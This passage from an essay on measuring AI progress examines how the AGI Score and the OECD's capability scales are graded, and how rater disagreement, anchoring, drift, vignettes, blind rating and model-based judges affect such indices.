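The results in the last column come from Khoja and Hiscott, who also report earlier ones. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 43.8% on the same part of SPACE, where people average 88.9%. In a little over a year, OpenAI's models closed more than half the gap between GPT-4o and the human average, but this progress earned them no points in the AGI Score. If the graders had awarded the 2 visual reasoning points in proportion to a model's score relative to the human average on that test, GPT-5 would have earned about 1.6.

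The four points for not making up facts are the largest block that depends on a single pass mark. A developer could cut the rate of made-up answers from 30% to 6%, which users would notice, without changing the score. A further cut from 6% to 4% would add four points, more than a tenth of the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Someone watching the total would think that years of work had made no progress on the problem and that it had then suddenly been solved.

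Rules that require several skills at once make the jumps larger. For visual perception, a model earns two points if it is proficient at one of five tasks, such as recognising objects or captioning images, and four points if it is proficient at all five, so proficiency at a second, third or fourth task adds nothing. GPT-5 got two points. One of the five tasks is spotting physically impossible events in videos, and according to Khoja and Hiscott, the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance on a test of this. That weakness alone would have kept any of them from earning the other two points.

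A high pass mark is easy to rate against, and it keeps a system from earning points for work too unreliable to use. But it makes the score a poor guide to how fast a skill is improving. Forecasters would do better to look at the underlying test results, where they exist.

### Whether a workaround counts

GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage is the largest gap in its profile, and it depends heavily on the rules of the test. The graders tell the model something, such as the names and hobbies of several invented people, then ask about it in a new session after the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experience. They switch off external tools, and models like GPT-5 do not change after training, so nothing from the first session remains for the second.

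People work around this problem by using a model's *context window*, the limited amount of text it can read at once. If a programmer puts an entire codebase or a month of notes into a long context window, the model will answer as if it remembered them. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and does not count them as memory. It argues that rereading everything is slow and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails for work that builds up over days or weeks. It also treats internet search as a substitute for reliable recall, one that cannot replace memory of private experience.

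Graders give credit for a long context window elsewhere. GPT-4 earned two of three points for reading comprehension, partly because its window was too small for long documents, and GPT-5 earned all three. Graders allow search for questions about current affairs, which belong to general knowledge, but turn it off when they check whether a model makes up facts. Nobody can know this week's news without looking it up, so allowing search there is defensible. The other choices are defensible too, but a different team could reasonably have chosen otherwise.

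How much would it matter? Suppose the graders let a model write notes to a file in one session and read them in the next. Of the ten points for long-term storage, five are for things that a text file handles well:

- a user's preferences
- the steps of a procedure
- the gist of a story
- what happened in earlier conversations
- short passages word for word

GPT-5 might earn all five points by taking good notes, which would raise its total from 57% to 62% without any change to the model.

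Some of these tests would also be hard for people who couldn't use notes. In one, the model sees 10 to 20 words and two days later must name at least 90% of them, with few wrong additions. Many well-educated adults would probably fail to recall 18 out of 20 words after that long. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that its 100% describes someone who has mastered all the tested skills, not just anyone with a college degree.

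The better rule depends on the forecast. Someone who wants to know when AI will be able to handle a client's affairs for a year should probably give credit for notes, because human assistants keep them too, but someone who wants to know whether researchers have built a machine that learns from experience should not. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* asks only that people who publish a score disclose such choices, which seems modest given that this choice could change the total by five points.

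How long a model reasons before replying also affects its score. GPT-5 answered in "Auto" mode, in which the model adjusts its own reasoning time. Longer reasoning helps with hard puzzles, but unnecessary reasoning lowers the score on speed tests, and GPT-5 sometimes reasoned at length about simple requests. A grader who used a slow mode for the puzzles and a fast one for the speed tests could report a higher total than any single setting achieves.

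### What a zero means

GPT-4 is the natural starting point for the AGI Score because it is the earlier of the two models. It scores zero in four of the ten fields, and a zero can have quite different causes.

| Meaning of the zero | Example |
|---|---|
| The system has no such ability | GPT-4, as graded, could not take in sound |
| The system has some ability, but less than the first point requires | GPT-5's visual reasoning, with 70.8% on part of SPACE |
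| The grader could not run the test | A model that cannot load a three-hour film gets no point for answering questions about films |

GPT-4 got zero for vision and hearing because the graders treated it as a text-only model. A psychologist testing a blind person would leave out the picture puzzles rather than record a zero for visual reasoning. The choice is less obvious for an AI system, because lacking an image input does limit what it can do. But adding an input is a different kind of progress from improving a skill, and the starting score determines whether the scale distinguishes the two.

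| Treatment of GPT-4's zeros in vision and hearing | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ability: keep both fields | 27 of 100 (27%) | 57 of 100 (57%) | 30 points |
| Not tested: leave both fields out for both models | 27 of 80 (34%) | 47 of 80 (59%) | 25 points |

Khoja and Hiscott list support for images and audio among GPT-5's main improvements, along with a larger context window and better mathematics. The image and audio fields supplied 10 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4. Another two points came from the parts of working memory that use images, either alone or with text or sound. So about 40% of the apparent progress came from tests that GPT-4 could not attempt. Forecasters should not expect that gain to repeat, because a developer can add image input only once.

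A capable system can score low for this reason, as GPT-4 did on working memory. It earned both of the points available for text but none of the eight for sounds, images and combinations of them, so it scored 2 out of 10. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) puts the working memory of GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, above the 99.9th percentile of people on the WAIS-IV, a standard intelligence test for adults. The two results are compatible because the WAIS-IV measures working memory with tasks that are easy for a language model, such as putting mixed letters and numbers in order.

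*Uneven Evolution of Cognition* also includes GPT-4 Turbo among "multimodal" models, which handle more than text. If a rater had used that version as the starting point, the vision score might not have been zero. Anyone who publishes a starting score should therefore name the exact version and the date, since a product's abilities can change while its name stays nearly the same.

Scoring ability below the first pass mark as zero distorts progress in another way. GPT-4 scored 0 for on-the-spot reasoning, and *A Definition of AGI* describes its ability there as negligible. But the suggested pass mark for deduction is 86% on a logic test, the human level, so a model could answer most of the questions correctly and still score 0. GPT-5 scored 7. Some of that improvement probably happened below the pass marks, between models that would all have scored 0, so someone who knows only the two scores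 will overestimate how fast progress was at the start.

Zeros can also hide progress, because a system can score zero on a task whether it cannot do it or does it slowly. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 3 for speed, with points for reading, writing and arithmetic and zeros on the other seven tasks. Many of those seven use images, sound or a computer mouse. *A Definition of AGI* explains that GPT-4 lacked the abilities these tasks require, while GPT-5 had them but was slower than an average well-educated adult.

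The starting score also depends on whether "AI" means one system or the best system in each field. The AGI Score grades one model at a time. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude models made up facts far less often than GPT-5, and Khoja and Hiscott considered voice models from the startup Sesame AI far ahead of those from the largest companies. A rater who took the best system for each field might have started above 57%. The OECD instead uses the best system for each ability. It rated AI at 3 for creativity because of AlphaZero, a 2017 program that discovered surprising strategies in board games. The OECD considered language models typical of level 2, so one could later reach level 3 without changing the rating.

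### Progress above the ceiling

GPT-5 already had 10 out of 10 for mathematics in 2025, so no later result can raise that score. The requirements for full marks are modest, which fits the aim of describing a well-educated adult, who need not be a mathematician. For arithmetic, more than 95% on a set of school word problems is enough, subject to the usual checks. The hardest algebra and geometry questions are at the level of MathCounts, an American competition for pupils aged about 11 to 14, and the hardest calculus questions are at the level of the first years of university.

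AI was already far past that level when *A Definition of AGI* appeared. Khoja and Hiscott note that the best language models had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose contestants are among the world's strongest school-age mathematicians. In 2026 AI moved on to problems that professional mathematicians had been unable to solve. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report a solution to a longstanding open problem in July in *AISN #77*, an AI newsletter. A model that solves such problems and one that just passes the calculus questions both get 10 on the AGI Score, which Hendrycks also led the work on.

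The ceiling affects the total as well. GPT-5 was missing 43 points, and the table shows where a later model could find them.

| Field | Points GPT-5 was missing |
|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 10 |
| Speed | 7 |
| Working memory | 6 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 6 |
| Visual processing | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 4 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 |
| General knowledge | 1 |
| Mathematics; reading and writing | 0 |

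A successor that was vastly better at mathematics, writing and general knowledge, but no better at anything else, would score at most 58%. The total could therefore stay flat while language models improve rapidly at the work people most often use them for. Conversely, a company could add up to ten points by giving its model a working long-term memory, without improving the model at mathematics.

This is partly deliberate. Each field's score is capped, so excellent mathematics cannot make up for a lack of memory. That is sensible for an index meant to show how close AI is to the full range of human abilities, but it becomes a problem when people use the same number to judge how fast AI is improving in general.

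Companies that rank models by test results can replace tests when models reach the ceiling. Artificial Analysis, which tests models from many developers, now lists MATH-500 under "Legacy Evaluations" in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, together with AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition. MATH-500 is a sample of the same problem collection used to set the AGI Score's pass marks for algebra and geometry. New tests leave room for further progress, but their scores don't mean the same as scores on the old tests. Designers of an anchored index can similarly leave 10 where it is and stop seeing progress, or redefine it and lose the comparison with earlier years.

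### When the ratings grow old

In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* also took its AI scores from the original table, though it appeared in November 2026, when GPT-5 was more than a year old.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rates newer models on other scales, estimating eight abilities for six systems from Google and OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, at 3.70, and four of the other systems averaged between about 2.6 and 2.9. Its largest lead was in planning and simulating actions, where it scored 4.25 and the next-highest system scored 2.37. These figures don't convert to an AGI Score because they come from a statistical model with its own units. The AGI Score would also be a poor way to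 detect a planning gap like this, because it gives planning a single point, which GPT-5 already has.

The OECD's ratings are older still. They describe the best systems of November 2024, and the OECD published them in June 2025.

| Ability | Rating (of 5) | Leading systems in November 2024 | What the experts found lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | Sound reasoning, accuracy, learning from use |
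| Social interaction | 2 | Language models; Sony's robot dog AIBO | A body and an identity in language models; problem solving in AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning and software-checking programs | Reliability on problems stated in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | In language models, results clearly distinct from existing knowledge |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Using unfamiliar information, judging their own knowledge |
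| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | Learning step by step from experience, noticing gaps |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | Coping with large changes in lighting and objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in controlled factories | Coping with clutter and movement |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, factory automation | Tasks with several steps, reliable work with people |

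The OECD planned an update for early 2026, but its overview still showed these ratings in June. The OECD had postponed assessing AI agents released in 2025, which carry out tasks over many steps, until the next edition.

Judging by the reasons in the last column, the problem-solving rating is a strong candidate for the one that has aged worst. The experts thought language models were too brittle for level 3, including the preview of o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Less than a year later, successors to that kind of model were reaching gold-medal scores in mathematics and programming olympiads. These contests do not test everything in the level 3 description, but their problems are stated in words, and winning a gold medal requires reasoning that isn't brittle.

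The creativity rating also looks out of date, at least for language models. The OECD placed them at level 2 on the grounds that they depend on text people have already written and so cannot produce anything substantially different from what people already know. A model that solves an open mathematical problem contradicts that reasoning, because nobody knew the solution before.

The decision to leave out agents matters more each year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the testing organisation METR concluded that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. If specialists who continually test models find this difficult, a panel that meets every year or two will struggle to keep up.

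Some of the ratings may have held up better. The experts kept knowledge, learning and memory at 3 because AI could not learn gradually from experience, and GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage points to the same weakness in 2025. The ratings for manipulation and robotics concern robots, so progress in language models is weak evidence about whether those ratings have held up.

An old rating is most misleading when a forecaster uses it as a starting score for today. Suppose the OECD rates AI's problem solving at 4 in November 2028, up from 2 four years earlier. A forecaster who copied the 2 into a spreadsheet in late 2026, and labelled it 2026, would conclude that the rise had taken two years. To avoid this mistake, forecasters should record when the experts judged the systems, not when the rating was published or looked up.

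Even with the right dates, the comparison will work only if the level descriptions stay the same. The OECD has said it may need to harmonise its treatment of hallucination across the scales. If it rewrites the descriptions when it updates the ratings, AI could move up or down a level without having changed. To separate the effect of the new descriptions from changes in AI, the OECD would have to re-rate the November 2024 systems against the new descriptions.

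## Disagreement and drift among raters

Two careful raters can apply the same description to the same system on the same day and still give it different scores. On the invented robotics scale, a robot reaches 5 when it clears and wipes the table in a kitchen it has never seen. One rater may have seen only the maker's video, while another has watched the robot drop plates for a week. Even with the same evidence, they may disagree about which kitchens count, because one pictures ordinary family kitchens and the other includes a ship's galley. If they settle on family kitchens and agree that the robot succeeds in 80% of them, they may still disagree about whether that is enough for a 5.

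Raters can differ in their evidence, in how they read an anchor, and in their *cut-off*, the performance they require before they award a level. It helps to know which of these is causing a disagreement, because sharing evidence won't change anyone's cut-off, but a description that gives a figure, such as success in nine kitchens out of ten, would change it.

### A measure of agreement

Suppose two raters score six robots from 0 to 10.

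| Robot | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 4.3 |
| Second rater | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Gap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.0 |

The raters match exactly on only two robots, but on three of the others they are just a point apart. A good measure of agreement should count a gap of one point as milder than a gap of three. It should also allow for the agreement that two people would reach by luck. *Weighted kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1968, does both. In its simplest form it is

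$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}|x_i - y_i|}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - y_j|}$$

where *n* is the number of systems, and *x* and *y* are the two raters' scores. The top of the fraction is the average gap between the two scores for the same robot, which is 1.0. The bottom is the average gap across all 36 ways of pairing one of the first rater's scores with one of the second's. Those gaps add up to 86, so the average is 2.39, which is what one would expect if the raters had handed out their scores at random. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1.0/2.39, or 0.58. Perfect agreement would give 1, and agreement no better than chance would give 0.

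Half of the disagreement comes from robot F. If the second rater had also given it an 8, kappa would have been 0.81, so six systems are too few for a stable result.

Kappa also reflects consistent differences between raters, which a correlation does not. If the second rater had scored every robot one point above the first, the correlation would be perfect, but kappa would be only 0.65. This difference matters for an index because, if the first rater did the scoring one year and the second the next, every robot would seem to gain a point without having changed.

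The formula treats all one-point gaps as equal, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee. Halving and squaring the labels, as in the earlier example, gives a kappa of 0.51 for the same judgements. Researchers with more than two raters or missing scores often use Krippendorff's alpha instead. Like kappa, it compares observed with expected disagreement, and it has a version for ordered scores.

### Computer scientists and the adult skills test

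The OECD has twice asked computer scientists how AI would do on its Survey of Adult Skills, which tests people aged 16 to 65 on everyday reading and mathematics. Eleven experts took part in 2016, and a second panel of 11, including six from the first, took part in 2021. The second panel disagreed so much about mathematics that the OECD added four specialists in 2022.

The second panel rated each question from 0% (confident that AI could not answer it) to 100% (confident that it could). Nobody had built an AI system for this test, so the experts had to imagine a team spending up to a year and $1 million adapting existing methods. The OECD gives the results question by question in *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* and summarises them in *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*.

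| 2021–22 ratings | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 11 | 15 |
| Questions | 57 | 56 |
| Share AI could answer, by majority vote | 80% | 66% |
| Average size of the majority | 78% | 62% |
| Average majority if experts had tossed coins | 64% | 61% |
| Questions on which two-thirds of experts agreed | 48 | 18 |
| "Maybe" and "don't know" answers | 20% | 12% |

A measure of agreement has to allow for chance. Excluding unsure answers, each mathematics question had about 13 votes. If 13 people toss coins, the larger side contains 61% of them on average, so a majority of 62% shows almost no agreement beyond chance. But the experts were not guessing, since five of them thought AI would fail nearly every mathematics question and four thought it would pass nearly every one. They were also more certain about mathematics than about reading, so confidence among raters does not necessarily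 mean that they agree.

The experts broadly agreed about what the AI of the day could do, and their ratings differed mainly because they read the task differently. One question shows a salesperson's mileage log and asks how much the firm owes for the last trip. Some experts gave high ratings, arguing that a team could train a system on many similar tables. Others gave low ratings because they doubted that a single system could also handle all the maps, graphs and pictures in the rest of the test.

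Experts also disagreed partly because none of them could know every recent system, and because there was less research on mathematics questions like these than on reading. They also differed in how they used the answer options. In 2016 they could answer only Yes, No or Maybe, and some used Maybe when they were really uncertain, while others used it for a hesitant Yes.

Discussion didn't resolve the disagreement. The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills* describes a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings privately, see how the group answered, and may then revise. The 11 experts discussed their results for four hours, mostly the questions they had disagreed on, and none of them changed a rating afterwards.

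For the four specialists, the OECD added nine example questions and asked each to describe one system that could take the whole test. They all understood the task, but their ratings still ranged from very low to mostly positive. The remaining disagreement was about the hypothetical year of preparation. Three thought the field was moving fast enough for a team to succeed within the year. The fourth rated the methods that existed that day, though he too expected AI to pass the test within a year.

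A larger panel would not have helped much. The OECD ran a similar study with science questions from PISA, its test for 15-year-olds. It contacted 189 computer scientists in addition to a core group of 12, and 33 of them completed the survey. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023), their ratings were similar to the core group's and varied about as much. Averaging over more people reduces random error, but it doesn't resolve differences in how they interpret the question.

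The same volume checks the ratings against a real system. GPT-3.5, a 2022 model from OpenAI, solved 12 of 16 science questions. The experts' average confidence was on the right side of 50% for 13 of the 16, and their three misses were fairly close to 50%, at 47%, 55% and 62%. The OECD concludes that experts can judge the state of the art correctly. That conclusion is rather generous, since someone who predicted success on every question would have been right 12 times.

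Other PISA results suggest that the panel's ratings were more accurate for reading, where its members agreed, than for mathematics. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that GPT-3.5 solved 73% of the reading questions, close to the panel's 80% for adult reading. In mathematics, EdCentral, an education site, gives OECD figures of 28% for March 2022 and 46% for March 2023, well below the panel's 66%. PISA is a different test, and the panel was allowing for a year of preparation, so the gap in mathematics does not prove the optimists wrong.

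The differences between raters can be larger than the progress they are trying to measure. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) reports that three members of the 2016 expert panel expected AI to solve 40% of the hardest mathematics questions by 2026. The full panel thought AI could already solve about 75% of them in 2016.

### The pull of last year's score

Raters who have seen the starting score may stay too close to it. Psychologists call this the *anchoring effect*, in which a number people have seen pulls their later estimates toward it. This can happen even when the number is irrelevant. The term is easily confused with the anchors of a scale, which are descriptions that raters are supposed to use.

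Tversky and Kahneman described the best-known example of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Offering people money for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

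Anchoring has replicated well. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues tested four anchoring questions on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples for *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014). One question asked for the distance from San Francisco to New York, after telling some people it was more than 1,500 miles and others it was less than 6,000. All four effects were larger than in the original study. Anchoring seems less dependable when people decide what they would pay for familiar goods. In 2012 the economists Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found that random numbers had very little effect on such valuations.

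Expertise only partly protects raters from anchoring on a number they have seen. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale had estate agents look round a house and value it, using identical information apart from the asking price. When the asking price was $65,900, the agents valued the house at $67,811 on average, and when it was $83,900, they valued it at $75,190. The gap between the valuations was 41% of the gap between the asking prices. If AI raters behaved the same way, a panel that thought last year's score was 6 would rate this year's AI about 0.8 points higher than a panel that thought last year's score was 4.

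Because AI usually improves from year to year, raters who stay close to last year's score tend to understate progress. Earlier scores also influence raters who are meant to check them independently. The AGI Score's designers invite readers to grade models themselves, but a reader who has already seen the published 57% is likely to give a score closer to it than one who has not.

Unlike a random number, an old score shows where earlier raters drew the line between levels. New raters who never see it may draw the line somewhere else. A sensible compromise is to have raters give their own score first, then show them the old score and the evidence for it, and let them explain any change.

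### When raters raise the bar

*Rater drift* is a change over time in what raters require for a given score. Suppose a rater gives AI a 6 for coding in 2025. By 2026 AI can do much harder work, but the rater has come to take that work for granted and gives it a 6 again, so readers of the index would conclude that AI had not improved. Drift is especially likely for scores without a description of their own, such as 6 on the invented scale, and for scores whose descriptions rely on phrases like "human level".

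Changes in people's own abilities are unlikely to explain the drift. The OECD found that adult reading skills in 19 countries barely changed, on average, over 13 to 18 years. But ratings can still drift if raters change their minds about what the human baseline includes.

The OECD's two mathematics panels show how much that can matter. The share of questions that a majority of experts said AI could answer fell by 14 percentage points between 2016 and 2021–22, a result the OECD calls implausible. The table gives the share of Yes answers from the six experts who took part both times, leaving out the questions on which they were unsure.

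| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |
| **Average** | **58%** | **67%** |

Rus explained that in 2021 he was imagining a more general system that could handle such tasks as flexibly as a person. Without him, the average would have risen by 24 points instead of 8. He may have changed his standard because AI had improved, but the second study also told experts to imagine a single system for the whole test, so the instructions may have caused the change.

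There is broader evidence that people change what they count as intelligence as machines advance. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how chess stood for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to the article, this barely made the news, though the test had been the main benchmark for machine intelligence since 1950.

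These are anecdotes, but Santoro and Monin tested a similar idea in *The AI Effect* (2023). In one experiment, as described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential 20 traits are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think machines lack, such as personality and morality. The experiment shows that reading about AI can change people's idea of what is distinctively human. Participants did not score any AI systems, so the result is only indirect evidence of rater drift.

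Raising a standard can also be justified. People once expected that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess well, but Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Chess was a poor test of general ability, so it made sense to stop using it as one. The Turing test has a similar weakness, because a machine can pass as human in a short conversation without being able to do a day's work. Scientific American makes this point too, adding that our understanding of intelligence has grown.

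Raters can tell a correction from drift by rescoring earlier systems under the new standard, as the OECD would have to do if it rewrote its level descriptions. If a 6 for coding now requires work on large programs, last year's score may fall from 6 to 4, and a 6 this year will then show up as progress. If raters apply the higher standard only to new systems, both years will show a 6 and the progress will be hidden. Raters can also check whether the people in the human baseline would meet the new standard. If most experienced engineers would fail it, it no longer describes their level.

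### Examples instead of adjectives

In *Retranslation of Expectations* (1963), the psychologists Smith and Kendall tried to make rating scales for hospital nurses less open to interpretation. They asked head nurses for examples of good, average and poor behaviour for each quality to be rated. Other nurses, who did not know which quality each example was meant to illustrate, then matched the examples to the qualities. Smith and Kendall dropped any example that was matched to the wrong quality. Judges scored the rest, and the examples on which they closely agreed became the anchors. Psychologists call the result a *behaviourally anchored rating scale*.

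An AI index could do the same. Programmers would write down what they had seen coding systems do, such as "fixes the bug but breaks a feature in another file." Other programmers would decide which field each example belonged to and what score it deserved, and the designers would discard the examples they disagreed on. Some of the OECD's level descriptions, by contrast, still depend on words like "reliably".

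The evidence for these scales is disappointing, given how much work they take. In *Performance Rating* (1980), Landy and Farr reviewed decades of research and concluded that a scale's format made little difference to the quality of ratings. Training the raters seems to help more. In *frame-of-reference training*, raters score sample performances, learn what scores experts gave and why, and try again. In *Rater Training for Performance Appraisal* (1994), Woehr and Huffcutt combined many studies and found that this training improved accuracy by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. For an index, this suggests writing good examples once and having every new rater practise on them.

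### Anchoring vignettes

Clear examples and training are meant to give all raters the same cut-offs. Another method lets raters keep their own cut-offs and corrects for the differences afterwards. It uses *anchoring vignettes*, which are short descriptions of imaginary cases that every rater scores along with the real one.

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, used the method to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. But roughly 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of an imaginary person, described in a vignette, who suffered in silence because nothing could be done. When King and colleagues compared people's self-ratings with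 their ratings of the vignettes, Mexican respondents ranked higher than Chinese respondents.

For coding, the vignettes could describe two imaginary systems:

- **Low:** fixes a mistake in a single file after the user points out the line.
- **High:** adds a feature to a program of 50,000 lines from a one-paragraph request, though a reviewer has to correct one change in five.

Two raters score both vignettes and the best real system of 2025. A year later, the first rater scores the vignettes again, along with the best system of 2026.

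| Rater and year | Low vignette | High vignette | Real system | Position of the real system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater, 2025 | 4 | 7 | 6 | Between the two |
| Second rater, 2025 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Between the two |
| First rater, 2026 | 3 | 5 | 6 | Above both |

In 2025 the raters' scores are two points apart, but both raters place the real system between the two vignettes, so they differ only in their cut-offs. In 2026 the first rater gives AI a 6 again. The raw score shows no progress, but the rater now places AI above both vignettes. The method uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't require equal steps, but it also can't show how far the new system is above the higher vignette. The index will soon need a harder vignette.

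The correction works only if raters use the same cut-offs for the vignettes as for the real system and all understand the vignettes in the same way. In *Slipping Anchor?*, Bago d'Uva and colleagues (2011) tested both assumptions using a survey of older people in England about their memory and mobility, and found evidence against each. With AI, the second assumption may hold less well over time. A rater in 2026 may suppose that any system able to add a feature can also test its own work, because current systems do, even though the vignette does not mention testing. Designers can reduce this risk by stating what the imaginary system cannot do.

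### Blind ratings, old systems and machine raters

Raters can't be influenced by a system's reputation if they don't know which system they are scoring. In *blind double rating*, two people separately score the same evidence without seeing the system's name, release date, previous score or each other's answers. OpenAI used blind grading in GDPval, a 2025 test of AI on professional work. Gizmodo reports that professionals compared AI work with work by people in their own field, without knowing which was which, and judged each piece better than, as good as or worse than the other. Blinding is harder for an index because a rater who follows AI closely may recognise a system from what it can do. Two blind raters can also drift in the same direction, so their agreement stays high while the meaning of their scores changes.

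Re-rating old systems can reveal such drift. TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, has its markers rescore some answers from the previous round to check that they are as strict as the earlier markers. An AI index could keep the evidence behind each rating, such as recordings, test results and finished work, and mix some of it in with the new evidence. If a system that scored 5 in 2024 gets a 3 on the same evidence in 2026, the raters have become stricter. It is then safer to compare the old and new systems using only the 2026 ratings. Adding two points to all the new scores would be a mistake, because the steps on the scale may be unequal.

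The OECD could have used this check in 2021 by asking its six returning experts to rate the AI of 2016 again. It may soon have a better opportunity, because it has planned monthly surveys of a standing panel of AI experts. Including one old system in each survey would add little work and would show within a year or two whether the panel's standards were changing.

Language models can also do the rating. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* used GPT-4o to apply its 0-to-5 levels to more than 16,000 test questions, far more than a panel of experts could manage. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared GPT-4's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers with those of human experts. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers,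 GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. It also tended to favour longer answers. Today's models are much more capable, but anyone who uses one as a rater should still run the swap test, which only requires judging each pair twice.

For an index, the main advantage of using an AI model as a rater is that its standards will not rise as AI improves, as long as the designers keep its files. It could score the systems of 2026 and 2030 with the same instructions and cut-offs. The designers need to be able to run the model themselves, because companies change and withdraw the models they offer online. The model can still make the same mistakes every time, and extra copies of it would repeat them, so people need to check a sample of its scores. By 2030, a model from 2026 may also be unable to understand the work it is judging. The designers would then have to bring in a newer model and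 have both score the same set of older systems, as they would when replacing a human rater.

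## Whether equal scores mean equal capability in different fields

Even if raters agreed perfectly, a 6 in one field might not match a 6 in another. Suppose a coding system and a household robot both score 6 on the invented index. Each score is based on descriptions written for its own field, and no common standard links the two sets. For the scores to mean the same thing, the systems would have to be equal in some other respect, such as the share of people they outperform, the effort still needed to reach 10, or the usefulness of what they can do now.

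Two systems can be equal in one of these respects and far apart in the other two, as these made-up figures show.

| | Coding system | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 | 6 |
| Share of adults it outperforms | 96% | 1% |
| Research still needed to reach 10 | 20,000 person-years | 200,000 person-years |
| Value of the work it could do in a year | $100 billion | $100 billion |

The two systems would be equal if scored on usefulness, but scoring them by how many people they outperform would put the robot near the bottom of the scale, because almost every adult is better at housework. However, the coding system's 96% depends heavily on which people it is compared with.

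Forecasters would most like to know how much effort remains, but nobody can measure that until the work is finished. A rater who scores by remaining effort is making a forecast, and anyone who forecasts from that score is repeating the rater's guess. Equal remaining effort also wouldn't mean equal time. If two fields each need 20,000 person-years of research, and 10,000 people work on one and 1,000 on the other, the first will take two years and the second 20.

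Money is the natural unit of usefulness, but usefulness measured this way depends on prices as well as on AI. If cleaners' wages double, a cleaning robot becomes more valuable without getting any better at cleaning. This dependence on prices is fine for a forecast about jobs but misleading in a measure of technical progress.

The OECD's scales come closest to measuring remaining effort, because the experts ordered the levels by how hard they are for AI. But a different team wrote each scale, and the levels show only the order of difficulty, so moving from 4 to 5 could take much more effort in vision than in language.

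### Average people on one scale, experts on another

The OECD lists as a limitation of its indicators that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. It plans either to make the comparisons consistent or to keep the differences where they are informative. The creativity and vision scales show how much the choice of comparison group matters.

| | Creativity | Vision |
|---|---|---|
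| Level 5 | Equals world-class creators, for example by writing an international bestseller that critics acclaim | Equals human vision in all the conditions a person might meet |
| Level 4 | Equals the general population, for example by writing a funny and personal wedding speech | Comes close to human vision on many tasks, but cannot do everything a person can |
| Level 3 | Produces valuable, new and surprising work, for example by winning a video game with an unexpected strategy | Equals people in some settings, but copes with only some variation in lighting and objects |
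| Rating in November 2024 | 3 | 3 |

An AI that matched an ordinary adult in both creativity and vision would score 4 for creativity and 5 for vision. Someone who saw only the scores would think its creativity lagged its vision. Both fields were at 3 in November 2024, but AI was one level below ordinary adults in creativity and two levels below them in vision. The manipulation scale uses another baseline, since its level 5 requires a robot to match a skilled person working under strict time limits.

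The ratings also rest on very different amounts of evidence. Computer scientists have tested language and vision systems for decades, while the OECD had to rely on expert judgement for social interaction and creativity. The OECD's chapter on the scales describes the evidence each team had.

| Ability | Evidence behind the rating |
|---|---|
| Language | Tests for about 20 kinds of task, from a field with thousands of tests |
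| Vision | 120 applications, plus judgements of 32 component skills from the literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT |
| Manipulation | 11 benchmark tasks, with no comprehensive tests for levels 4 and 5 |
| Creativity | Examples of existing systems, with no comprehensive tests |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Analysis of what each system's design makes possible |

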